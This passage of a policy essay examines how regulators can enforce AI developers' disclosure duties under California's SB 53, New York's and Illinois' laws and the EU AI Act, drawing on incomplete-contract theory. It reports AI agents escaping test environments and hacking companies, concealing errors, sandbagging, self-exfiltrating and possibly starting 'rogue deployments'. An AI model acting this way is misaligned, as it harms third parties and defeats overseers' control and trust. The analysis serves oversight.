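# General and Specific Disclosure Duties for AI Developers: What a Less-Informed Regulator Can Enforce

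## What AI developers know that regulators do not

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In August 2025, European Union rules took effect that require these companies to tell the authorities about the safety of their models, and the governors of California and New York signed similar laws by the end of the year. Legislators can write such a duty in two ways. A specific duty names the event or document that the company must report, what the report must contain and when it is due. A general duty sets an open standard, such as anything material to safety, and leaves the company to work out what falls under it. Under either duty, the regulator depends on a company that knows far more than the regulator does.

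### What a developer learns, and what an outsider can see

Developers train a model by using a huge body of text and other data to adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, in a long run on specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. By the end of training, the developer knows what went into the data, how much computing the run used and which problems came up. Some of this information bears directly on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. An outsider who has never seen the data cannot tell whether the developer filtered it.

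Developers test their models with evaluations, which are set tasks that measure what a model can do (such as finding a flaw in software or helping a novice with a pathogen) and how it tends to behave. Staff and hired experts also attack the model on purpose, a practice called red-teaming. Many large developers have published a safety framework, which defines thresholds of dangerous capability and the precautions the company will take if a model crosses one. The developer has every test result, including unfavorable ones, while the public usually gets a summary, called a system card, that is released with the finished model.

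The knowledge that is hardest for outsiders to get comes from companies' internal use of their models. Companies use their best models for their own coding and research, sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) group what a company knows about these models into four categories: how far their capabilities exceed those of the public versions, which tasks they do and for how long without human steering, what safeguards surround them, and who may use them for what. When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it even without the company's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Internal use produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in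 AI Regulation*. Outsiders then learn only what the company chooses to release.

Outsiders cannot close this gap in knowledge by building a comparable model themselves, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Developers have also volunteered little information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers for openness in 2024. The average score was 34% on training data, 31% on measures against risk and 15% on the effects of their models in the world. These scores predate the laws, so they may be out of date.

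AI developers sometimes invite outsiders to examine non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its independent evaluation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also drew on non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents working inside these companies (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from published material, and companies can decline to give evaluators this access.

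### Three kinds of ignorance

Economists call this information asymmetry. In George Akerlof's standard example from 1970, the seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one and the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI: a customer cannot see whether an AI agent is well governed, and a regulator cannot see what a model learned from, so a developer that spends money on good governance earns too little for it. For a disclosure law, it matters a great deal what kind of information the regulator lacks.

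Some of what developers know is already recorded in their files. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In September 2026 it disclosed six further incidents under its own new framework for reporting "misalignment", model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. In some of them, AI systems had hidden errors, as The Irish Times reported in *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). A regulator could hardly have asked about these incidents before they were disclosed. Kwon and Casper note that the power to demand information is of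 little use to an official who does not know which company to ask, or for what. A duty to come forward avoids this problem. It can be enforced to some extent because, if the company's records surface later in a lawsuit or through an employee, an official can compare them with what the company reported.

Care, meaning how hard the company tried, is harder for a regulator to observe. It includes whether the monitoring software was running, whether anybody read its alerts, and whether the testers worked at drawing out a dangerous ability or stopped at the first reassuring score. Outcomes reveal only a little about this effort, because luck also affects them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends on how careful the company was. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents, while under test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform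 that hosts AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement from the office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI answers that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, and that every major laboratory has run into the same problem. No court has yet tested these claims.

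The attorney general took up the question of care only after a publicly visible accident. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and has left detailed questions about those incidents unanswered, even under subpoena. If that is right, even a subpoena did not show the state how the company ran its tests. A disclosure duty can make a company describe its precautions, but the company writes that description, and checking it takes someone with inside access. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR staff member, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

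There are also facts that nobody knows, partly because of the state of the science. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and tests before release cannot anticipate every way in which a model might fail. If a law demands such knowledge, developers can only guess. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of guidelines that call on developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, which developers may be unable to foresee.

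Companies also lack some information because they chose not to look for it. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its practices too closely, since it would have to disclose what it found. A disclosure duty cannot make a company share information it does not have. But a company that never ran a test knows that it did not, and a law can require it to disclose that.

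### How a disclosure duty differs from other rules

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to hand over information. On its own it does not set a level of safety, so a company that truthfully reports an alarming model has complied. A safety standard does set a level, such as a minimum of protection for model weights. A licensing scheme requires a company to get the regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it has happened.

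Guha and colleagues compare disclosure with registration, licensing and auditing. They use "disclosure" only for information that goes to the public and call it registration when the information goes to the government. The AI laws mix the two, and "disclosure duty" here covers both. Guha and colleagues explain persuasively why legislators like disclosure. An agency has to understand a technology well enough to write a workable safety standard for it, but it can require disclosure by ordering companies to share whatever is "relevant" or "material". Lawmakers can also agree on disclosure more easily. They can require the police to reveal their use of facial recognition if they agree that the public should know about it, whereas to ban that use they must agree that its harms outweigh its benefits.

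Disclosure duties save a regulator much less once it wants to know whether the disclosures are true, because it then needs people who can read them critically. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability for this reason. They think accountability is impossible without transparency, but that disclosures often need separate verification before they lead to any accountability.

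*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that liability is needed alongside disclosure, because disclosure alone will not give a company enough reason to be careful when the harm falls on third parties and the information asymmetry is large. But a person who sues has to connect the injury to something the developer did, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the secrecy of companies' risk management among the reasons harms are hard to trace. Liability therefore depends on disclosure too, and it also requires an injury, which many of the most worrying events in AI development do not produce.

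### Public and confidential disclosure

Developers can disclose information publicly or to the regulator in confidence. The main argument for public disclosure is accountability. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize it, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technological harm and government agencies are short of staff. For example, in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group has no inspection powers, but it could raise the question of a breach because the promise was public and the promised documents were missing.

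Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Details of how a company trains its models and divides its computing power are valuable trade secrets. Publishing them could also speed up competition, since a company that learns a rival has shifted computing power towards internal research may feel obliged to follow. Security is the strongest reason. A full description of the monitoring software, or of the tricks that got past it in a trial, would help an intruder, and perhaps a misaligned model as well. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. They add that companies may be more open with reviewers who promise to keep the findings confidential.

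*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a finer division. Developers would report details of training runs, including upcoming ones, only to government. They would share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is blurred, because a technique for making a model behave well is both a commercial asset and a safety measure.

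When developers' disclosures are confidential, journalists, researchers and watchdogs cannot spot what is missing from them, so that job falls to the regulator alone. In California and New York, the confidential reports on internal use are summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking them. The value of a confidential disclosure duty therefore depends largely on the regulator's ability to ask follow-up questions.

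### Five test events

The hard cases for a disclosure law arise before anyone is hurt. Kolt and colleagues want reports to cover both actual injuries and "near misses", harms that could have happened but did not. The five events below are invented, and nobody is harmed in any of them.

A company that notices the theft of its model's weights has a clear fact to report, even if no harm has followed. The thieves could still cause harm because they can run their copy without the company's safeguards for as long as they like. Liability does not yet apply because no harm has occurred, and an immediate public announcement might point other thieves to the same weakness. A confidential report would give the government time to prepare.

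(B) An AI agent under test enters another company's systems, and nobody is hurt. Similar incidents have happened. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In another, which Fischer and Presta recount, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The developer is not the only possible source of information in this case, since the victim may detect the intrusion, though perhaps without learning who was behind it.

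(C) An evaluation gives ambiguous signs that a model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Suppose a model scores well below its predecessor on a test of hacking skill, and a few passages in its recorded reasoning could mean either that it held back or that the test was badly set up. The company has the scores and transcripts, which outsiders lack, but it does not know which explanation is right.

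(D) Staff disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Some evaluators believe it would give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, while others think it repeats what is in textbooks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Each group of evaluators knows its own opinion, but it is unclear what the company as a whole knows.

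(E) The firm decides not to run a test that might reveal a danger. The reason may be cost, a deadline, or a lawyer's advice that the firm would have to report a bad result to the regulator. There is no incident to report or result to hide, only the decision, which may be a line in a planning document or an unrecorded conversation.

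## How specific and general disclosure duties differ

Whether a developer has to report any of these five events depends on the wording of the duty. A disclosure duty has four dimensions: its trigger (the event or date that sets it off), what the company must disclose, how soon it must do so, and who judges whether the duty applies. The content and deadline may be specified more or less exactly. The company normally judges first whether the duty applies, and a regulator or court may do so later.

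Legislators can settle each of these points in advance or leave it open. A hypothetical clause such as "Report any theft of model weights within five days, giving the date, the model and the way the thief got in" settles them all, so it is a specific duty. It hardly matters who judges whether a theft took place, because most people would agree. "Promptly tell the regulator anything material to safety" is a general duty that leaves every point open. The company has to decide whether an odd test result is material, how much to tell the regulator about it and how long it may investigate first. Legislators sometimes add a general duty, called a catch-all clause, to cover what a list of specific duties omits.

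Most real clauses mix specific and general terms. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The deadline is exact, but the developer has to judge which changes are material. Legislators can also specify the event and leave the deadline and content vague. Classifying individual clauses is therefore safer than classifying whole laws.

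### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, by applying it to what somebody has done. Someone has to decide what the law requires in either case, so the choice is largely about who does that work and when.

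Rules usually cost more to write, because their authors have to study the subject first. Standards cost more to use, because companies must predict what a court would decide and the court must then decide it. Suppose a rule that precisely lists reportable events costs an agency $1 million more to write than a one-line standard, and a company spends $10,000 more on lawyers and experts each time it applies the standard instead of the rule. The rule is then cheaper overall once companies have applied the duty more than 100 times.

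A company has to apply a duty to report "anything material" whenever something odd happens in a test, whether or not it ends up reporting. Companies therefore apply the duty far more often than they report, which strengthens the case for a specific list of what to report. A legislator who overlooks this might expect too few uses to justify the list, because there are only a few frontier developers and serious accidents are rare.

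Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out in advance what it requires. An engineer who learns that somebody has copied the weights can see at once that a rule about stolen weights applies. Under a standard, she has to ask a lawyer, who may have to ask a scientist, and the answer may still be a guess.

Kaplow's comparison is harder to apply to AI disclosure for two reasons. First, he treats the costs as public knowledge, whereas an AI regulator would have to learn much of what it knows about them from developers. Second, a standard gets its content only when a case reaches an adjudicator. Other people can see a reckless driver, but if a company quietly decides that a fact is immaterial, nobody can bring a case unless the fact comes out some other way.

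Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude, and a standard can acquire very fine distinctions after the event. This helps in reading AI statutes, where a clause may look precise but contain a phrase whose meaning only a court can settle.

### How specific should AI requirements be?

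*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. It places each requirement separately on a scale from high-level principles to specific rules. The limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far the companies' incentives match the public's. Who should supply the detail depends on other factors, since legislators, agencies and the bodies that write voluntary standards differ in their expertise and in how fast they can revise a text.

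Schuett and colleagues recommended beginning with principles, closely monitoring how developers comply, building up regulators' expertise and adding rules over time. For example, they would keep the requirement to test for dangerous abilities abstract, because best practices did not yet exist and a developer's own staff know best how to bring out what its model can do.

Schuett and colleagues make an exception for disclosure. They think requirements to report on models and share information should be "quite specific", because the kinds of information governments need are fairly clear and many companies already publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property, so their incentives may differ sharply from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues would let regulators write the details, since collecting information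 is ordinary work for an agency.

This argument is convincing for documents that every model needs, but weaker for incidents, which the chapter puts under the same heading. Anyone who lists reportable incidents has to guess how models will go wrong, and Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. By their own test, a duty to report incidents should perhaps be more abstract than a duty to publish a model card.

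They wrote before the main laws took effect. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws follow the same template, with a list of incidents in the statute itself.

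The European Union's approach is more layered and closer to what Schuett and colleagues describe. Its AI Act contains a broadly worded duty. Most of the detail is in guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces the duty, and in a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from a legal research institute, points out that neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts. Officials can revise both much more easily than legislators can amend a statute.

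### California's SB 53

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have further duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four categories:

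1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

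The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

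The first three categories are specific because they depend on harm that has already happened. An official can usually establish whether somebody died, although whether a model "materially" contributed may be harder to establish. But because these categories require harm, the law omits many dangerous events. LawAI gives the examples of a foreign state that steals weights and an agent that escapes its test environment to commit a cyberattack, neither of which will often qualify. The fourth category needs no injury, but it contains a standard, which in Kaplow's terms means that somebody has to decide most of its content afterwards. LawAI argues that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether an incident "demonstrates" a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

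The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Once it finds that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline also depends on there being a "critical safety incident", so it does not seem to cover an imminent danger outside the four categories.

An incident report must include only four items, according to the codified section in Counsel Stack, a legal database: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. A few honest sentences would probably be enough to comply.

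SB 53 also requires disclosures when no incident has occurred. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. The timing is fairly specific, although the developer can set another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The content is almost entirely open because, as LawAI warns, the developer decides which assessments to carry out and how thoroughly.

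Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, outside evaluators and incident response. The word "approach" is loose, so a company has wide freedom over what to promise, but it must then comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. The framework fits Kaplow's definition of a rule because its content is fixed before the conduct it governs. Unusually, though, the company writes the rule, so a vague framework leaves the state little to enforce.

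Transparency reports are easier to check. A developer must publish one by the time it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can see whether the report exists and covers the required topics, though not whether its summaries are fair.

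From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a company or model is covered. The review does not include the four categories of incident, although the governor has separately ordered officials to propose a new definition.

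### New York and Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* states that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports to contain the same four items as California's. The states differ mainly in their reporting deadlines.

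New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but accounts disagree on when that period starts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) states that legislators won a duty to report an incident that the company reasonably believes has occurred, whereas California's duty applies only when one definitely has. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) instead quotes a description that starts the 72 hours at the company's "determination" that an incident has occurred, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the same reading. Both accounts date from around the signing, when the state still planned to rewrite much of the law.

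The difference could decide a case, because a company can put off a deadline that runs from a determination by continuing to investigate. If the deadline runs from a reasonable belief, the company may have to report while it is still unsure. "Reasonable belief" is the vaguer phrase, and it would probably get information to the state sooner but also lead to more false alarms and more argument about what was reasonable.

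Illinois legislators adopted the second approach. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the bill they passed gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reporting period can therefore begin before the company itself concludes that an incident has occurred. An official who later obtains internal messages can argue that the company had sufficient facts on Monday even though its managers did not reach that conclusion until Friday. As in California, only listed incidents count, so a reasonable belief that something alarming but unlisted has happened creates no duty to report.

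According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive obligations begin only in 2028. The law also requires independent audits. Fisher Phillips reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will register developers and issue regulations and guidance. If the office's powers extend to incident reporting, it could make that duty more detailed without a new statute.

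The states have also prepared for federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, and it breaches state law if it fails to follow that text. Illinois has a similar procedure, which also covers risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 created a federal reporting duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

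### The EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reporting duty covers only incidents, but it is otherwise largely general because somebody has to judge which information is relevant and when a delay becomes undue.

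Legislators defined "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, before they added the rules on models. The definition covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, stealing a company's data would not count as harm to property.

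The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines adds "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as the copying out of a model's weights. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice likewise includes serious cybersecurity breaches that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. LawAI argues that these words cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on it, partly because the guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which the model copies itself out. This seems a reasonable reading of the purpose, but no court has confirmed it, and a company that didn't want to report could point to the narrower text of the Act.

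The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists these as 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. They contain much more than the short statement that California requires, and a regulator can check later evidence against them.

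OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The same article therefore works as a fairly specific duty for signatories and a more general one for a company outside the Code. Kodama and Chen note that companies outside the Code may also face more information requests.

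The Act is also limited in which models it covers, and no list of incidents would widen that scope. It covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. LawAI considers it less certain that the Act covers models still in development or used only internally, although it sees arguments for a wider scope. SB 53 covers internal models in principle, but only those above its computing threshold. For models below the threshold, California encourages reports but does not require them.

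### The five test events under each law

The table applies SB 53 and the EU rules to the five invented events. In each event, the developer is large and has signed the Code of Practice, and its model exceeds California's computing threshold and is on the EU market. Only the theft of weights clearly requires an incident report, and only in the EU. Whether the agent's intrusion requires one is debatable under both laws. The other three events are mostly outside the incident duties, but parts of them may appear in the documents that developers must produce at fixed times.

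| Event | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, with no harm so far | No incident report, because the category for weights requires death or bodily injury. | Report within 5 days under the Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach. The wording of the Act alone is doubtful, since none of its listed harms has occurred. |
| An agent under test enters another company's systems, and nobody is hurt | Usually no report. The fourth category could apply if the agent deceived its developer to get past controls and the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". | Arguable. On LawAI's reading, a breach by the model counts, and the 5-day limit applies if it is serious. On a narrow reading of "property", no report is due. |
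| A test gives ambiguous signs that the model underperformed on purpose | Probably no report. The developer would have to conclude that the model was deceptive, that it subverted controls or monitoring, and that catastrophic risk rose materially. | No serious incident. The test result may still appear in the evaluation results that the Code expects companies to report. |
| Staff disagree about whether the model has crossed a danger threshold | No incident. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessment and its results at release, and the quarterly summary may cover internal use. Neither duty mentions disagreement among staff. | No serious incident. The Code expects the evaluation results, and the company has some freedom in how it presents a divided opinion. |
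| The firm decides not to run a test that might reveal a danger | No incident, and no assessment to summarise. If the firm's published framework promised the test, the firm has broken its framework, but it has no express duty to report that. | No serious incident. The Act separately requires model evaluations, so the firm may have breached that duty without having to report the decision. |

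## Why the law cannot list everything: the theory of incomplete contracts

Three of the five invented events fall mostly outside the incident duties in California and the EU. Legislators could lengthen their lists, and if a long enough list covered every danger, they would have little need for general duties. Economists have studied a similar problem in business contracts since the 1980s. They asked why contracts leave out important things even when the parties have good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, and who gains from the gaps.

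### Why contracts have gaps

Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his part in this work. His prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), describes a power plant that moves next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two companies sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The mine can also charge a high price for switching to better coal, because the plant has no other mine nearby.

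An agreement like this, which does not say what must happen in every situation, is an incomplete contract. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the reasons economists usually give for such gaps. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or they may foresee so many that describing them all would cost too much. They may also leave out a term because a court would have to understand it and check the facts before enforcing it. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, adds that the cost of reading a clause matters as much as the cost of writing it. A statute with 200 categories of incident would have the same drawback, since the engineers who notice incidents would have to know the categories.

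Governments also give their own agencies incomplete instructions. Tirole mentions the US Department of State, whose mandate is to promote the country's long-range security and well-being, and the commissions that must set "just and reasonable" prices for electricity. Neither mandate specifies what to do in particular circumstances. Legislators are therefore used to open terms, but they can question an agency's officials and cut its budget if they dislike how it interprets its mandate. Under a general disclosure duty, a private company is the first to interpret the open terms.

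### Who decides what the text leaves out

Hart and Sanford Grossman came to think that the most important question about an incomplete contract is who may decide the things it does not mention. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart define owning a machine as holding every right over it that you have not given away.

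These unwritten rights affect how people behave before anyone uses them. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with a chef on a luxury yacht. By spending 100 to learn a new cuisine, the chef can provide a service worth 240 to a rich customer, the only person who would pay for it. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so the people whose cooperation is needed will split the gain later. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the customer and can expect a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the training costs, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and has to bargain only with the customer. He can then expect 120, which is more than the training costs.

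Hart also applies the theory to prisons that private companies run for the government. The elaborate contracts cover food, hygiene, health care and education, but according to work by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, they are significantly incomplete on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can save money by hiring cheap guards without breaking its contract, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. The case resembles AI disclosure because the government wrote a detailed document but left gaps in the parts of the work that are hardest to describe.

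A frontier developer owns its computers and test records, and it may decide for itself whatever a disclosure law does not require. This power over unwritten cases is its residual discretion, and it may extend to whether an official can look at anything at all. Grossman and Hart mostly assume that one party can audit the other whoever owns the assets, but they allow in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case who learns what depends on who owns the assets. If a disclosure law gives the regulator no right to inspect test records, the company can normally refuse to show them.

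### When both parties know and no court can tell

Much of the theory depends on the difference between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the other party can learn it, and verifiable if somebody can prove it to a court or another neutral decision-maker. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) credit this distinction to Grossman and Hart.

Suppose a developer hires an outside laboratory to test a new model. A careful test costs the laboratory $60,000 and is worth $200,000 to the developer. A cursory test costs $10,000 and is worth nothing. The laboratory knows which kind it performed, and the developer's engineers can tell from the report. A judge cannot tell, because both kinds of test produce a thick report full of tables and each side can find an expert to support its position.

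If the contract pays $100,000 on delivery, the laboratory earns $90,000 from a cursory test and $40,000 from a careful one, so it has an incentive to do the cursory test. A clause that promises payment only for a careful test does not help, because the developer could call any report cursory after reading it and the laboratory could call any report careful. Both parties know which test was done, but the court would have to guess, so they cannot make the payment depend on it.

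Now suppose the laboratory hopes to do nine more tests for the same developer, each with a profit of $40,000 if it does the work carefully. If the contract guarantees all ten tests, the laboratory can do cursory work every time. If the developer is free to stop after any report, one cursory test gains the laboratory an extra $50,000 but puts $360,000 of future profit at risk. The developer is therefore better off with a contract that does not fix the number of tests, even though a court could easily enforce that number. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998) showed more generally that when some conduct is unverifiable, the parties may do best to leave verifiable terms open as well, so that they can respond to what they see. They called this strategic ambiguity.

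For AI regulation, this is an argument for leaving the regulator's response open. If a statute allowed officials only one meeting a year with each company, officials who noticed evasive answers but could prove nothing would have no way to react. If they could choose whom to question and how often, they could question the evasive company more. It is a weaker argument for leaving the company's duty open, because the company already knows the facts and the ambiguity would give it more freedom to withhold them.

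In 1988, Oliver Hart and John Moore examined how unverifiable facts affect the renegotiation of contracts. As Tirole describes it, one of their assumptions is that a court can see that a planned sale did not happen but cannot find out whose fault it was. Similarly, an official who receives no incident report cannot tell from that alone whether there was no incident or the company kept quiet about one.

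Their 1988 paper also shows how documents reach a court. In Hart's account of it, the plant offers the mine a low price for coal, the mine asks for a high one, and they trade before either has signed anything. Without a signed document, the coal counts as a gift. In a dispute, the mine will sign and produce the plant's low offer, because a low price is better than nothing. The plant will not produce the mine's high offer. The court sees only the documents that their holders choose to show it, so it enforces the low price.

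### From contracts to disclosure law

In the example of the laboratory, both sides at least know the truth. A regulator usually does not, so it has two obstacles to overcome: it must first learn the fact and then prove it. The case that disclosure duties are hard to enforce can be set out in four steps:

1. No list of reportable events can foresee every danger.
2. An open standard covers the dangers that the list misses only if the state can later prove a breach.
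3. The company holds most of the proof.
4. Therefore, a specific duty fails because a company may lawfully say nothing about unlisted dangers, and a general duty fails because a company can unlawfully say nothing without much risk that anyone will prove it.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, but each premise is only partly true.

### Can a list foresee every danger?

Tirole doubts that unforeseen events explain as much about incomplete contracts as economists often claim. In his terms, rational parties never face unforeseen contingencies, only ones they cannot yet describe, and they may still know what they stand to gain or lose. A legislator who has no idea how an AI model might kill 50 people can still write "more than 50 deaths" into a statute, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does roughly this. A list of harms can therefore be nearly complete.

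But regulators also want to hear about warning signs, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A list of harms leaves these out, as most of California's list does. To list warning signs, legislators have to describe the circumstances that lead to harm, and they do not know what those are. The first premise is therefore much stronger for near misses than for accidents.

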